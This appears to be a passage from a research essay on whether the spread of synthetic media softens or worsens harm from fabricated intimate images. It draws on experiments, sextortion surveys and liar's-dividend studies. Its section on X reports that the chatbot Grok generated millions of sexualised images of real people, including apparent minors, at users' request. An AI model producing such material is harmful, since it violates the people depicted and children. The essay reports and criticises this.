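One possible reason fact-checks cleared the politician in Dan's study but did not help Pelosi and Buma is that the checks corrected different things. According to Petrova, the checks in the week-long study refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Someone who reads a rebuttal of Pelosi's views on the Capitol riot is, in a way, still reading about those views. A check that clears a politician of an affair tells readers that he did not do it, which is what they need to know to stop holding it against him.

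The source of a correction and how much it explains also matter. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the warning was a single line that seemed to come from a social media platform, and many participants preferred their own judgement. In an article, a journalist can explain where the footage came from, which fills the gap in the story as the arson explanation did in the warehouse experiment.

Viewers' earlier opinions probably play a part too. People had never heard of Dan's politician, so once they discarded the video they had no reason to think badly of him. A real politician has a party, a record and enemies, and a fake can revive dislikes that no fact-check has addressed. Most victims of fabricated images fall between these two cases, because their friends know them well and the strangers who find the picture do not know them at all.

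Timing does not explain the pattern well. Clark and Lewandowsky warned people before they saw the video, and Dan's fact-check came afterwards, but the fact-checks in the week-long study also came afterwards and failed. If anything, a later correction should work less well, because the viewer has already taken in the false information.

Dan's result is the more hopeful one for victims, since it involves a sexual accusation and a kind of correction that exists outside the lab. But it supports the saturation hypothesis less than it first appears to. Journalists check claims about politicians, but nobody publishes a fact-check about a 15-year-old, and her family would probably not want one. For saturation to protect her, general doubt about images would have to have the same effect as the specific, authoritative statement about one person that Dan tested.

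### Explicit images of a politician

*AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes a survey experiment in which 1,904 Americans scrolled through an imitation social media feed. The feed contained explicit, private or control images of a fictitious politician, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Those who saw the explicit images liked and trusted the politician less, thought them less competent and a worse leader, and were less willing to vote for them.

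The abstract calls the images deepfakes but does not say whether participants knew they were fake. If participants thought the images were real, the experiment measures the harm done by a fake that people believe, which defenders of the hypothesis that saturation reduces harm already accept is serious. If participants knew, the experiment would be the most direct evidence so far against the hypothesis, because a nude that everybody could recognise as fake still lost a politician votes. The experiment shows that explicit images damage a stranger's reputation, but not how much of that damage depends on people believing the images are real.

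The images hurt male politicians more than female ones, which surprised the researchers and does not fit easily with sexual double standards. One guess is that viewers assumed a man had sent the picture himself, perhaps to someone who did not want it, but saw a woman as the victim of a leak. If so, the penalty for men depends on a belief about what they did, and a fake that everyone recognised would hurt them much less. The experiment measured only what viewers thought of a candidate they had just met, not the fear and harassment that make up much of the harm women report.

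### From confessions to nudity

A fake bribery confession harms the person shown by making viewers believe he took money. Viewers who don't believe it have no sensible reason to think badly of him. But viewers may react to a nude image with desire, embarrassment or contempt whether or not they believe it is real. For this reason, experiments with fake confessions probably overestimate how much disbelief protects people shown in fake intimate images.

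There is also reason to suspect the opposite. Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants whether a man was guilty and gave them only one piece of evidence, so those who wanted to answer had to use it. A woman's colleagues are under no pressure to reach a verdict about her. Being naked is not an offence either, and once people accept that a picture is fake, it shows nothing she could be blamed for. Those who still want to blame her have to find another reason, as Bangladeshi police officers do when they ask women why they put their photographs online.

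The lower arousal in the small experiment with pictures of models suggests that a label can change how viewers feel as well as what they believe. But less arousal doesn't necessarily mean more respect for the person shown, since a group of boys who know that a picture is fake may find it less exciting but just as funny.

Knowing that an image is fake may also change people's beliefs about it more than their behavior. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2025 study of labels on AI-generated content, which found that the labels reduced belief but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the content. If that holds for intimate images, viewers who know an image is fake will still share it, and each new audience may include people who did not see the label.

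For the same reason, the recovery within a week may not help a victim whose picture is still spreading. If each viewer thinks a little less of her for a few days and then forgets, their opinion of her recovers soon after the picture stops circulating. Until then, new viewers will keep thinking less of her.

The experiments with the clearest results least resemble a victim's life. Participants rated people they would never meet on a scale those people would never see. A victim has to guess what her colleagues think from how they behave around her. Even if none of them still holds the picture against her, she may keep fearing that they do until one of them tells her otherwise.

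## Whether people come to doubt the right images

If synthetic media were widespread and unlabeled, viewers would have to become doubtful on their own, and they would have to doubt the right images. A woman shown in a fabricated image needs others to disbelieve it, and a woman whose real images have leaked would usually like people to disbelieve those too. But a woman with a recording of a man assaulting her needs people to believe it.

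### Telling a synthetic picture from a photograph

Estimates of how well people can tell AI-generated images from photographs vary widely. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, one at a time, and asked whether each was a photograph or AI-generated. They were right 85.2 percent of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran a similar quiz with 165 people, who were right 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

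Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the pictures they used. Pavão deliberately picked 120 difficult cases, while Kim and Kim used a broader set of portraits that two leading image generators produced in July 2025. Someone who makes several fakes of a colleague and sends only the most convincing one is also selecting a difficult case, roughly as Pavão did.

The people who most need to spot a fake may be the worst at it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, returned to the same experiment and found that accuracy fell from about 88 percent among people in their twenties to about 66 percent among those in their sixties, and that it fell faster with age on phones than on computers. A victim's classmates are likely to be good at spotting fakes, but her headteacher and grandparents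 less so, and a leaked picture usually reaches them on a phone.

Skill at spotting fakes also helps one group of victims at the expense of another. Take the imagined group in which 100 people have a fake in circulation and five have a genuine leak, so that any given picture has about a 5 percent chance of being real. Kim and Kim's participants correctly accepted 85.7 percent of the photographs and wrongly accepted 15.3 percent of the synthetic portraits. If viewers with that skill decide that a picture looks real, the chance that they are right is

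(5 × 0.857) / (5 × 0.857 + 100 × 0.153) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent. With Pavão's participants the chance would rise only from 5 percent to about 5.5. A woman whose real pictures have leaked is therefore safest among people who cannot tell the difference, whereas a woman shown in a fake is safest among people who can.

Viewers can also ask an AI model whether a picture is real. Kim, Kim and colleagues gave the portraits to 19 models, and two released in July 2026 outperformed young adults. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, identified all 132 synthetic portraits, so every portrait it called real was real. A "real" verdict from such a model would refute a false claim that a genuine picture was fake. But Fable 5 also called 22.7 percent of the real photographs synthetic, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 did so with 68 percent. Someone making such a false claim could therefore sometimes find a model that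 agreed.

All of this concerns neat portraits of faces. A fabricated nude often keeps the face from the original photograph, so there may be nothing wrong with the face to notice.

### Sharper judgement or general suspicion

People who see a lot of synthetic media may get better at recognising it. Among the phone users Kim and Kim studied, those who reported more exposure to AI scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.25), although younger people also see more of it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* reviews a 2025 experiment in which three kinds of training all made people better at spotting synthetic faces. But those faces came from an older type of generator, and learning its faults may not help people recognise newer images.

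People can know that fakes exist without being able to recognize them. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed people a set of videos that included one high-quality deepfake. Without a warning, 32.9 percent noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 percent of people who saw only genuine videos. Lewis et al. then told another group that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent selected the deepfake alone, and everyone else selected at least one genuine video. Choosing one video at random would be correct 20 percent of the time.

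So the warning made viewers suspicious but gave them little idea what to suspect. That is bad for journalism, but it is roughly what victims of genuine leaks would want. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning had a similar side effect, lowering guilt ratings for the man in the real video too.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Kim and Kim's participants accepted real photographs and rejected synthetic ones at almost the same rate, so these people, at least, had not started calling everything fake by the end of 2025. But they were taking a quiz in which half the pictures were real, and they had no reason to want any particular answer.

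Outside quizzes, people often have a reason to believe or doubt what they see. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study in which party loyalty strongly predicted how well people judged genuine videos of politicians but not how well they judged deepfakes. Presumably people found it easy to call footage fake when it embarrassed their own side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how Sudanese social media users reacted in March 2024 to a recording that supposedly incriminated General al-Burhan. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Commenters mostly distrusted it, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Most of the other distrust was political, and some people believed the recording and explained it away to suit their views.

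If people judge pictures of their classmates the same way, a popular girl will get the benefit of the doubt more often than an unpopular one.

Misplaced doubt can also harm someone who doesn't appear in the image. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no sign of manipulation in the video.

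### What politicians gain by crying fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. If the dividend exists, it should be largest when synthetic media is widespread.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments testing whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling real scandals fake. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In most of the experiments, participants either saw no response from the politician or read a statement calling the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what to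 believe these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

After a written report, both statements raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 percent to 32–34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. In one experiment, the researchers also asked whether the politician had really said the words. About 35 percent of participants thought so after a denial, compared with 44 percent when the politician did not respond.

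The statements mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues ran four such tests, and only one showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, the statement blamed opponents, and the experiment took place just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was high. Appeals to general uncertainty, the excuse that saturation is supposed to strengthen, did not work in either of their tests against video, although the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent between the first test and the second.

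Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a very different result in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either the politician's claim that the video was a deepfake or the politician's apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The difference is about one standard deviation, a large effect for a single false sentence.

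Some of the disagreement must come from the different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared a false denial of a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the accusation. The German participants also knew nothing about the politicians, and slurred speech is easier to explain away than a clear sentence. The later date may have helped too, because people had seen many more fakes by 2024, but no one has run the same experiment in both periods.

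Grohmann and colleagues also asked people to rate whether the video was technically manipulated, from 1 ("not manipulated") to 7 ("manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided". After the false deepfake claim, the averages were 5.21 and 4.12, so people were suspicious or unsure, but not many were convinced. People who had read an apology from the first politician still averaged 4.09, which means they were undecided about a genuine video even though the person in it had just admitted that it was true. This suggests that some viewers already doubt whatever they see.

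But the researchers estimated that the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the benefit, or 0.20 of the 1.22 points by which the claim raised leadership ratings. Most of the gain probably came from not having confessed.

A denial can also come from someone else. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed people a genuine political speech about the European Union's climate plans and gave some of them a false fact-check, which said either that the speech contained inaccuracies or that the video was a deepfake. Both versions made the video less credible. The effect lasted for three days and also appeared when the fact-check came three days late. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the claim of inaccuracies, and neither changed their opinion of the policy. A friend who says an intimate picture is fake a few days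 after it spreads might therefore still make it less credible, though perhaps with less effect on what people think of the victim.

### Whether a victim of a genuine leak can do the same

An intimate picture is more like the video in these experiments than the transcript, and that counts against the victim. Her position also differs from a politician's. The politicians in the experiments denied something to strangers who had no other evidence, whereas her former partner may still have the messages that came with the picture. She also wouldn't usually apologise, since she has done nothing wrong, so the large gap that Grohmann and colleagues found between denying and apologising matters little in her case. Her choice is between denying and saying nothing, as in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues.

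Falsely claiming that a real intimate video is AI-generated can also hurt a victim later, in a way that rarely affects politicians who make the same claim. If she tells her employer that the video is fake and later wants the police to charge the man who posted it, she has to say that it is real, and his lawyer can use the contradiction to attack her credibility.

It is hard to find a documented case of someone convincing others that a real leaked intimate picture was AI-made, partly because a successful lie leaves no record. Newspapers mostly report cases in which the denial did not end the matter, so their coverage makes denial look less effective than it is.

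The best-known example is a denial from India that may well have been true. In September 2023, an intimate video that seemed to show a married couple who ran a pizza restaurant in Jalandhar spread on social media. The couple said the video was fake and AI-generated, and that a blackmailer had sent it to them and demanded a large sum, according to Odisha TV's *'Intimate video' of Jalandhar’s Kulhad Pizza couple goes viral*. They refused to pay and asked people not to share the video.

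People shared the video anyway. Deccan Chronicle's *Kulhad Pizza couple breaks silence on leaked video controversy* reports that the wife hardly left her room and that sales at the restaurant fell by 90 percent. Some people accused the couple of releasing the video themselves to get attention, and NDTV's *'Kulhad Pizza' Couple Says Sex Video Row Hurt Business, Wasn't A Stunt* (2024) shows them still denying this almost a year later. "Which person would do this to themselves?" the wife asked. Calling the video a fake did not clear the couple, because people could still wonder who had made it and why, and some decided that the couple had.

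Even people who are telling the truth get questioned, sometimes by those on their side. In early January 2026, strangers began asking Kylie Brewer, who makes videos about feminist history, whether she had opened an account on a subscription site known for pornography. According to Complex's *Influencer Says AI Deepfakes Were Used to Make Fake OnlyFans Account*, they had seen fabricated images of her. She said that people assume "because the pictures aren't real, that it's not as damaging". Complex also reported on a celebrity who thought bots were behind the fuss over a fabricated video until her whole team phoned to ask whether it was real.

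Schiff and colleagues anticipated this. They suggest that if viewers are slow to believe someone who falsely calls a genuine video fake, they may be just as slow to believe someone who correctly calls a video fake, in which case there is no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

### The same excuse for perpetrators

A man who has filmed himself abusing women has more to gain from general doubt about whether videos are real than any of his victims. Prajwal Revanna, a former member of India's parliament, belongs to one of the most powerful political families in the state of Karnataka. In 2019 the family's driver found nearly 3,000 explicit videos on Revanna's phone, many of them showing women who had not consented, and secretly copied them. Brut's *Karnataka MP Prajwal Revanna Convicted in India’s Biggest Political Sex Scandal* reports that when the videos spread, Revanna's election agent made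 the first formal complaint to the police. He said the videos were "morphed", the usual Indian word for doctored, and meant to damage Revanna politically.

The claim that the videos were doctored did not keep Revanna out of prison. Police arrested him in May 2024, and in August 2025 a court in Bengaluru sentenced him to life imprisonment for raping a 47-year-old domestic worker. The claim did not help her either. The prosecutor told the court that she had tried to kill herself after the videos went viral, according to The News Minute's *Prajwal Revanna sentenced to life in prison for sexual assault*.

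Her case shows a conflict that defenders of saturation tend to overlook. A woman in her position might want her neighbours to think the video is fake and the judge to accept that it is real. Widespread doubt would make it easier to convince the neighbours but harder to convince the judge, and she cannot choose who doubts the video.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) treats the claim that evidence is a deepfake as an extension of older defences in which the accused says that malicious software or another person put the material on his computer. Investigators have developed ways of answering those defences in cases about child abuse images, but there is little work yet on answering deepfake claims. The accused does not have to prove the claim, and may only need to create a reasonable doubt or make the other side spend time and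 money showing that the recording is authentic.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes the same point about war crimes trials, where a commander might say that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him by causing delay, even if the judges eventually reject it. In a rape case, the victim has to endure that delay.

How convincing it is to call a real recording fake depends on the other evidence. In Scotland, one witness's word is generally not enough to prove the crucial facts of a crime, so a recording might be what supports a woman's account. If the accused casts doubt on it, she could lose the second source that the law requires. The claim that it is fake is much weaker where there are messages, other witnesses or the original phone. A court has months to look for these, while people who see a video online have a few seconds. Widespread synthetic media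 should therefore affect gossip more than verdicts, which is better for victims than the reverse.

Claiming that an image is fake is also a weaker defence against a charge of spreading it than against a charge of rape. British law covers sharing fabricated intimate images, as Reissman notes in *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*, so a man who posts a video of his former girlfriend gains little by calling it fake and would do better to say that someone else posted it.

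### Threats to publish a fake

Blackmailers offer a practical test of Johnson's prediction that fakes will make blackmail impossible, because they lose money if their threats don't work.

So far, threats that use fabricated images are spreading. Reissman reports that the FBI warned in 2023 about criminals who turned people's social media pictures into pornographic fakes and demanded payment. CameraForensics' *What is online child sexual extortion (‘sextortion’)?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software to investigators, cites Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the use of AI to make such images has increased substantially. American police trainers now include AI-generated images in their definition of sextortion, as in NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026).

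The surveys and hotline reports give very different shares for fabricated material.

| Source | Who the figure covers | Share threatened with fabricated or false images |
|---|---|---|
| Wolbers and colleagues | The 11.3 percent of 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18 who had ever experienced sextortion | Two in five, with digitally manipulated material |
| Thorn | 285 people aged 13 to 20 who had experienced sextortion before turning 18 | 13 percent with an AI-made nude; 23 percent with someone else's picture, passed off as theirs |
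| NCMEC and Thorn, cited by CameraForensics | Reports of child sextortion from 2020 to 2023 in which the tactic was clear | 11 percent, with images "in some way fake or inauthentic" |

The Australian figures, from *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025), amount to roughly 90 young people. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) is a survey by Thorn, an American child-protection charity, and NCMEC is the American centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation. "Digitally manipulated" can include ordinary photo editing, which may be why the Australian share is so much higher than Thorn's 13 percent. The hotline reports also date mostly from before the apps became widespread. Because of these differences, the three rows can't be read as a trend.

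Thorn's 23 percent may be the most informative figure in the table because these blackmailers did not need AI. They took a stranger's nude, said it showed the victim, and relied on other people believing them. Policing Insight notes that perpetrators sometimes threaten to share images that do not exist. A victim can't check what the blackmailer has, and may be too frightened to ask.

It is harder to say whether victims give in. In Thorn's survey, 18 percent sent more sexual images, and 15 percent stayed in or returned to a relationship with the person threatening them. Only 43 percent did none of the harmful things Thorn asked about. Thorn says that 79 percent of those asked for money paid through payment apps. That could mean that most people asked for money paid, or only that most of those who paid used payment apps. Thorn also did not separate threats based on fakes from those based on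 real pictures, so its survey cannot show whether fakes are any less effective.

The spread of fabricated sextortion is consistent with the saturation hypothesis, because fakes take so little time to make that blackmailers can profit even if few people pay. Suppose that a blackmailer needs ten hours of flirting to get one real picture, and that 30 percent of the people he then threatens pay. He receives an average of 0.03 payments an hour. If he can fabricate a picture and send a threat in six minutes, he makes ten threats an hour and matches that rate when only 0.3 percent of people pay, a hundredth of the share who pay over real pictures. We can therefore infer little from the number of threats about how often they work.

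Other figures suggest that many victims are right to refuse, at least when a stranger is responsible. In Thorn's survey, 8 percent of those who knew the blackmailer only online were aware of him carrying out a threat, compared with 33 percent of those who knew the person offline. But young people facing a blackmailer's countdown do not have these figures in front of them. George Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026) describes a July 2026 analysis of more than 5,000 Reddit posts by victims, which found that the distress often begins long before anyone shares an image. At that stage victims are reacting to a guess about what viewers will think, so they could keep paying for some time after viewers had come to doubt such images.

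Blackmailers do not always rely on their targets believing that an image is real. *Understanding Sextortion*, from the education organisation TeachBeyond, describes a case in which criminals took pupils' photographs from a secondary school's website and social media, turned them into explicit fakes and threatened to circulate them unless someone paid. The staff knew where the photographs had come from, so they could hardly have believed the fakes were real, but they still had to consider how the pupils would be affected if the images spread. The account gives no name or date, so it serves only as an illustration.

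The picture may matter even less when the person making the threat is a partner. Henry said in Zheng's article that partners and former partners use such threats to make someone stay, refuse custody of children or drop a protection order. In Thorn's survey, 37 percent of victims also faced threats of stalking or violence. A woman threatened in this way may give in even if she is certain that nobody would believe the picture.

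Blackmailers might also go on using fakes after people stop believing them because they can use the fakes to get real images. Giannini reports in *Young men increasingly targeted by sexual extortion* that speakers at an Australian Institute of Criminology conference said adolescents increasingly face extortion with digitally altered images, and that blackmailers press them for money or more sexual photographs. A boy who sends a real picture to stop a fake one from spreading can no longer truthfully say that all the blackmailer's images of him are fake.

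## Whether spread softens the stigma or multiplies the abuse

People may get used to fabricated intimate images even if disbelief protects victims only partly. A school that has dealt with ten of them may react less strongly to the eleventh, whether or not people believe it is real. This familiarity could lead people to judge the person shown less harshly, which would reduce the damage each image does. It could also make them more lenient toward whoever made the image, and more people may then make such images.

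### Judging the person in the picture

Eaton and colleagues measured how people judge a victim when they know the image is fake. In November 2024 they showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one nude image of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman. A designer had made the images with software, and they showed no real people, as the researchers told participants. The researchers then asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from the pictured person's social media page, turned it into a nude and shared it.

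Participants rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim on scales from 1 to 5. The perpetrator's responsibility averaged about 4.4. The victim's blame averaged about 2.4 for the making of the image and 2.5 for its sharing, so on average participants held the perpetrator mainly responsible but still put some blame on the victim.

The questions help explain why. One asked whether the person should have avoided posing for the original photograph, and another whether posting it meant giving up any say over what others made from it. Someone could answer yes to both without believing anything false. One Bangladeshi woman said police direct this kind of blame at victims, and saturation would not remove it.

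The experiment does not show how much less people blame a victim when they don't believe the image is real, because no group thought it was. The victim was also fictional, so participants may have been kinder or harsher than they would be about someone they knew.

Eaton and colleagues expected participants to blame women more than men, in line with sexual double standards, but found no significant difference. Participants did expect women to suffer slightly more harm than men. For the making of the image, the ratings were 4.17 and 4.04, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. American participants expected the making of the image to harm a Black woman less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). The researchers found no similar difference among British or Australian participants.

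The result about race matters for the idea that people will come to take fabricated intimate images less seriously. A viewer who decides that these pictures do little harm may stop shaming the woman, but he may also stop helping her. If Americans already think that some women suffer less from the same picture, those women could lose sympathy sooner than others.

### Judging the person who made it

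Henry and colleagues surveyed people in three countries and found strong condemnation of the abuse. They had respondents judge short invented cases that varied in who appeared in the image and what the maker did with it. Respondents thought it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and worse to make an image for distribution than to keep one for personal use.

The softer judgement about celebrities could be an early sign of people getting used to the abuse, since celebrities were the usual targets of the first face-swapped videos. It could equally reflect a belief that famous people have less claim to privacy, or that betraying a partner is worse than using a stranger. The survey data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

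Henry and colleagues also examined how familiarity with the technology related to people's views. Few respondents knew the technology well, which suggests that people can object to fakes without any experience of them. For the same reason, the survey provides little evidence about what people would think after seeing fakes for years.

Differences between men and women offer indirect evidence. The ten-country survey found that men are more familiar with this material. In Eaton's experiment, men held perpetrators slightly less responsible for making the image than women did (4.28 against 4.41) and expected the victim to suffer less harm (3.98 against 4.23), but they blamed the victim about as much (2.41 against 2.37). The more familiar group was therefore slightly more lenient toward perpetrators without blaming victims less, which counts against the saturation hypothesis. This evidence is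 weak because men and women differ in many ways besides familiarity, and men also excuse perpetrators more when the images are real.

### Who makes the images, and why

The same research team also asked a sample of 7,231 adults whether they had made, shared or threatened to share such images. In *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 3.2 percent said they had done at least one of these with AI-generated images since turning 18. The true share is probably higher, because people underreport behaviour that they know others condemn.

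The reasons that makers and sharers gave bear on Viola and Voto's forecast that perpetrators will lose interest once images stop recording real events. Makers most often said they wanted to try out the technology or show off, and sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Only 22 percent of makers and 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, the motive that public disbelief would frustrate most directly. Money motivated 12 percent of makers and 20 percent of sharers. Disbelief might reduce that income if it came from blackmail, but not if it came from selling images to people who knew they were fake.

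People gave these reasons for their own bad behaviour, and "it was a joke" is easier to admit than "I wanted to ruin her", so the share who meant to damage a reputation could well be larger than a quarter. The two motives can also overlap, as when a joke is funny because it humiliates someone. Still, people can try out a new technology without anyone believing the result, and showing off how well a fake turned out requires an audience that knows it is fake.

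If many people make these images out of curiosity about the technology, some may stop once they have seen what it can do. This is a better argument for a decline than Viola and Voto's because it does not depend on perpetrators caring whether a picture is authentic. But a decline would require new users to stop arriving, and every year more teenagers become old enough to be curious.

Viewers far outnumber perpetrators. Eighteen percent of respondents had deliberately looked at AI-generated sexual images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people, including 29 percent of men and 8 percent of women. Their most common reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to report feeling amused or aroused, and women to report feeling sorry for the person shown or disgusted with the maker. The researchers saw signs that viewing such images was becoming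 normal. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also notes that in earlier surveys people condemned making and sharing these images more consistently than viewing them.

More men than women report being targeted, though most images in public circulation show women. Perpetrators' answers also help to explain this difference. Perpetrators reported sharing images of men (56 percent) more often than of women (41 percent), and they most often targeted current or former sexual partners. So men are probably often targeted in private by people they know, while strangers who post in public mostly target women.

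### Whether interest is fading

If perpetrators were losing interest, counts of images and cases should have stopped rising. Hardly any of the available counts have.

In the 2023 survey of ten countries by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8 percent of adults admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share this material, compared with 3.2 percent in the newer survey. The countries and questions differ, so the figures cannot give a growth rate. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) write in *It Takes a Forum* that since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils making sexual images of classmates with AI, with at least 600 victims. More than 60 of the alleged victims came from a single North American case. These are running totals of reported incidents, so they can only rise, and journalists now look for such cases. They show that the abuse has spread to many countries but not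 whether it is speeding up.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have the best evidence on change over time. They counted weekly posts on three online forums from November 2024 to September 2025. Two events in the middle of that period should have discouraged perpetrators. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images without consent. A week later, one of the largest sites for fabricated intimate videos closed.

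To estimate what would have happened otherwise, the researchers used a synthetic control. For each forum, they combined the sections devoted to other pornography in the proportions that best matched the fakes section's history before April. If the fakes section then received more posts than this combination predicted, something had pushed the number up. They ran the same test on the other sections to see how often a gap of that size appeared where none was expected.

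| Section | Extra posts per week after April 2025 | Rank of the change among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Board for adult requests, first forum | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Fakes and deepfakes, second forum | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| AI-generated images, third forum | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Fakes, third forum | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Celebrities, third forum | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The first row needs some care, because ranking first among only ten sections would happen by chance one time in ten. But the increase was large, about a third of that board's average weekly traffic over the whole period. The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened discussions on the board, and 86 percent requested fabricated intimate images. Users commonly described the people they wanted to see as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and most of those people seemed to be private individuals.

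Some of the increase must come from people who moved over from the closed site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept this but think the total also grew. The fakes section of the second forum alone had 104,418 posts, more than twice as many as the closed site had received in about seven years. Activity there also began to climb in March, before either event. The third forum is a weaker measure because its label for AI-generated images also covers pictures of people who do not exist.

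Only the celebrity section shrank, and by too little to distinguish from chance. If the decline is real, it fits a broader shift in who appears in these images. The site that closed allowed only images of celebrities, and its contributors chose what to make. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) contrasts it with an anonymous forum where users request images of anyone they choose. The shift from celebrities to private individuals counts against the saturation hypothesis, because classmates and colleagues have more to lose from such an image than a film star does, and the people who see it know them.

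These counts don't refute Viola and Voto, who expected habits to change slowly, perhaps over decades. Synthetic media may not be widespread enough yet to have that effect. But the people posting on these boards keep asking for fakes, so knowing that the pictures are fake has not stopped them.

### What happened on X

The closest thing to a natural experiment began on 29 December 2025, when a new feature let users of the social network X have xAI's chatbot Grok alter pictures that other people had posted. Grok replies in public, so for the next eleven days anyone on X could see strangers asking for sexualised versions of photographs and getting them.

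*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, analysed a random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in those eleven days and classed 65 percent as sexualised. That comes to about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, and about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The definition included people in swimwear or underwear, and the researchers did not see the requests, so they could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. The number of fabricated intimate images was therefore lower than 3 million, by an unknown amount.

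Few viewers in this episode could have mistaken the pictures for real ones, because the request and the result appeared in the same public conversation. This is close to the common knowledge that Wells's argument relies on, so if people naturally shrug off images they know are fake, they should have done so here.

Some people dismissed the pictures. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk first responded with laughter. But the general reaction was condemnation, and people did not have to believe the pictures were genuine to object to them. On 9 January the company restricted the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits on undressing people. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X.

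People targeted by such images have objected too. Julie Posetti, who directs a research initiative on information integrity, writes that Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, asked for repeated images of herself to be removed and got no answer. Three teenagers in Tennessee have filed a lawsuit which, according to Harrison Dupré, alleges that abusers used one teenager's high school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual material of her and spread it online. Viewers outside the original conversation would not have seen a request that might have shown the material was fabricated. They could have believed it was real, and this may have caused part of the harm to her.

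The people who complain or sue are probably among the most distressed, and nobody surveyed the thousands of others, some of whom may have been only briefly annoyed. Nor did anyone measure what friends and employers thought of the women before and after, as a proper experiment would have. Much of the legal response also concerned children, whose sexualisation people would condemn however familiar it became.

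The abuse continued after the restrictions. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* reports on a sample of 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026 in which Grok produced an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05 percent), a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received it. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person shown, the share is 2.94 percent. The cases were spread across the period, with a daily share that was usually in the low single digits and rose slightly above 6 percent on one day.

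That 3 percent does not show a fall from the earlier 65 percent, because the two figures count different things. The 65 percent includes any sexualised image, even of an invented person, while the 3 percent includes only confirmed requests to sexualise someone real. Without a comparable count from before January, we cannot tell how far the restrictions reduced the abuse. The restrictions also make the episode a poor test of whether interest fades naturally, since the company cut off part of the supply after eleven days.

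The confirmed cases in the later sample came from 839 users, most of whom appeared only once, as one would expect of people trying out a new feature. But 170 repeat users accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of all cases, or about 34 each. Novelty may explain the motives of the one-time users, but it does not explain those of the repeat users.

Four in five of the people shown appeared to be women, and 86 percent of the conversations each concerned only one person. About 23 percent of the people seemed to be private individuals, though the software that sorted them by public role was right only about half the time. The researchers think the true share is higher.

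Complaining to the platform may not have helped much. The study also describes a 2024 test in which researchers reported images to X. X removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

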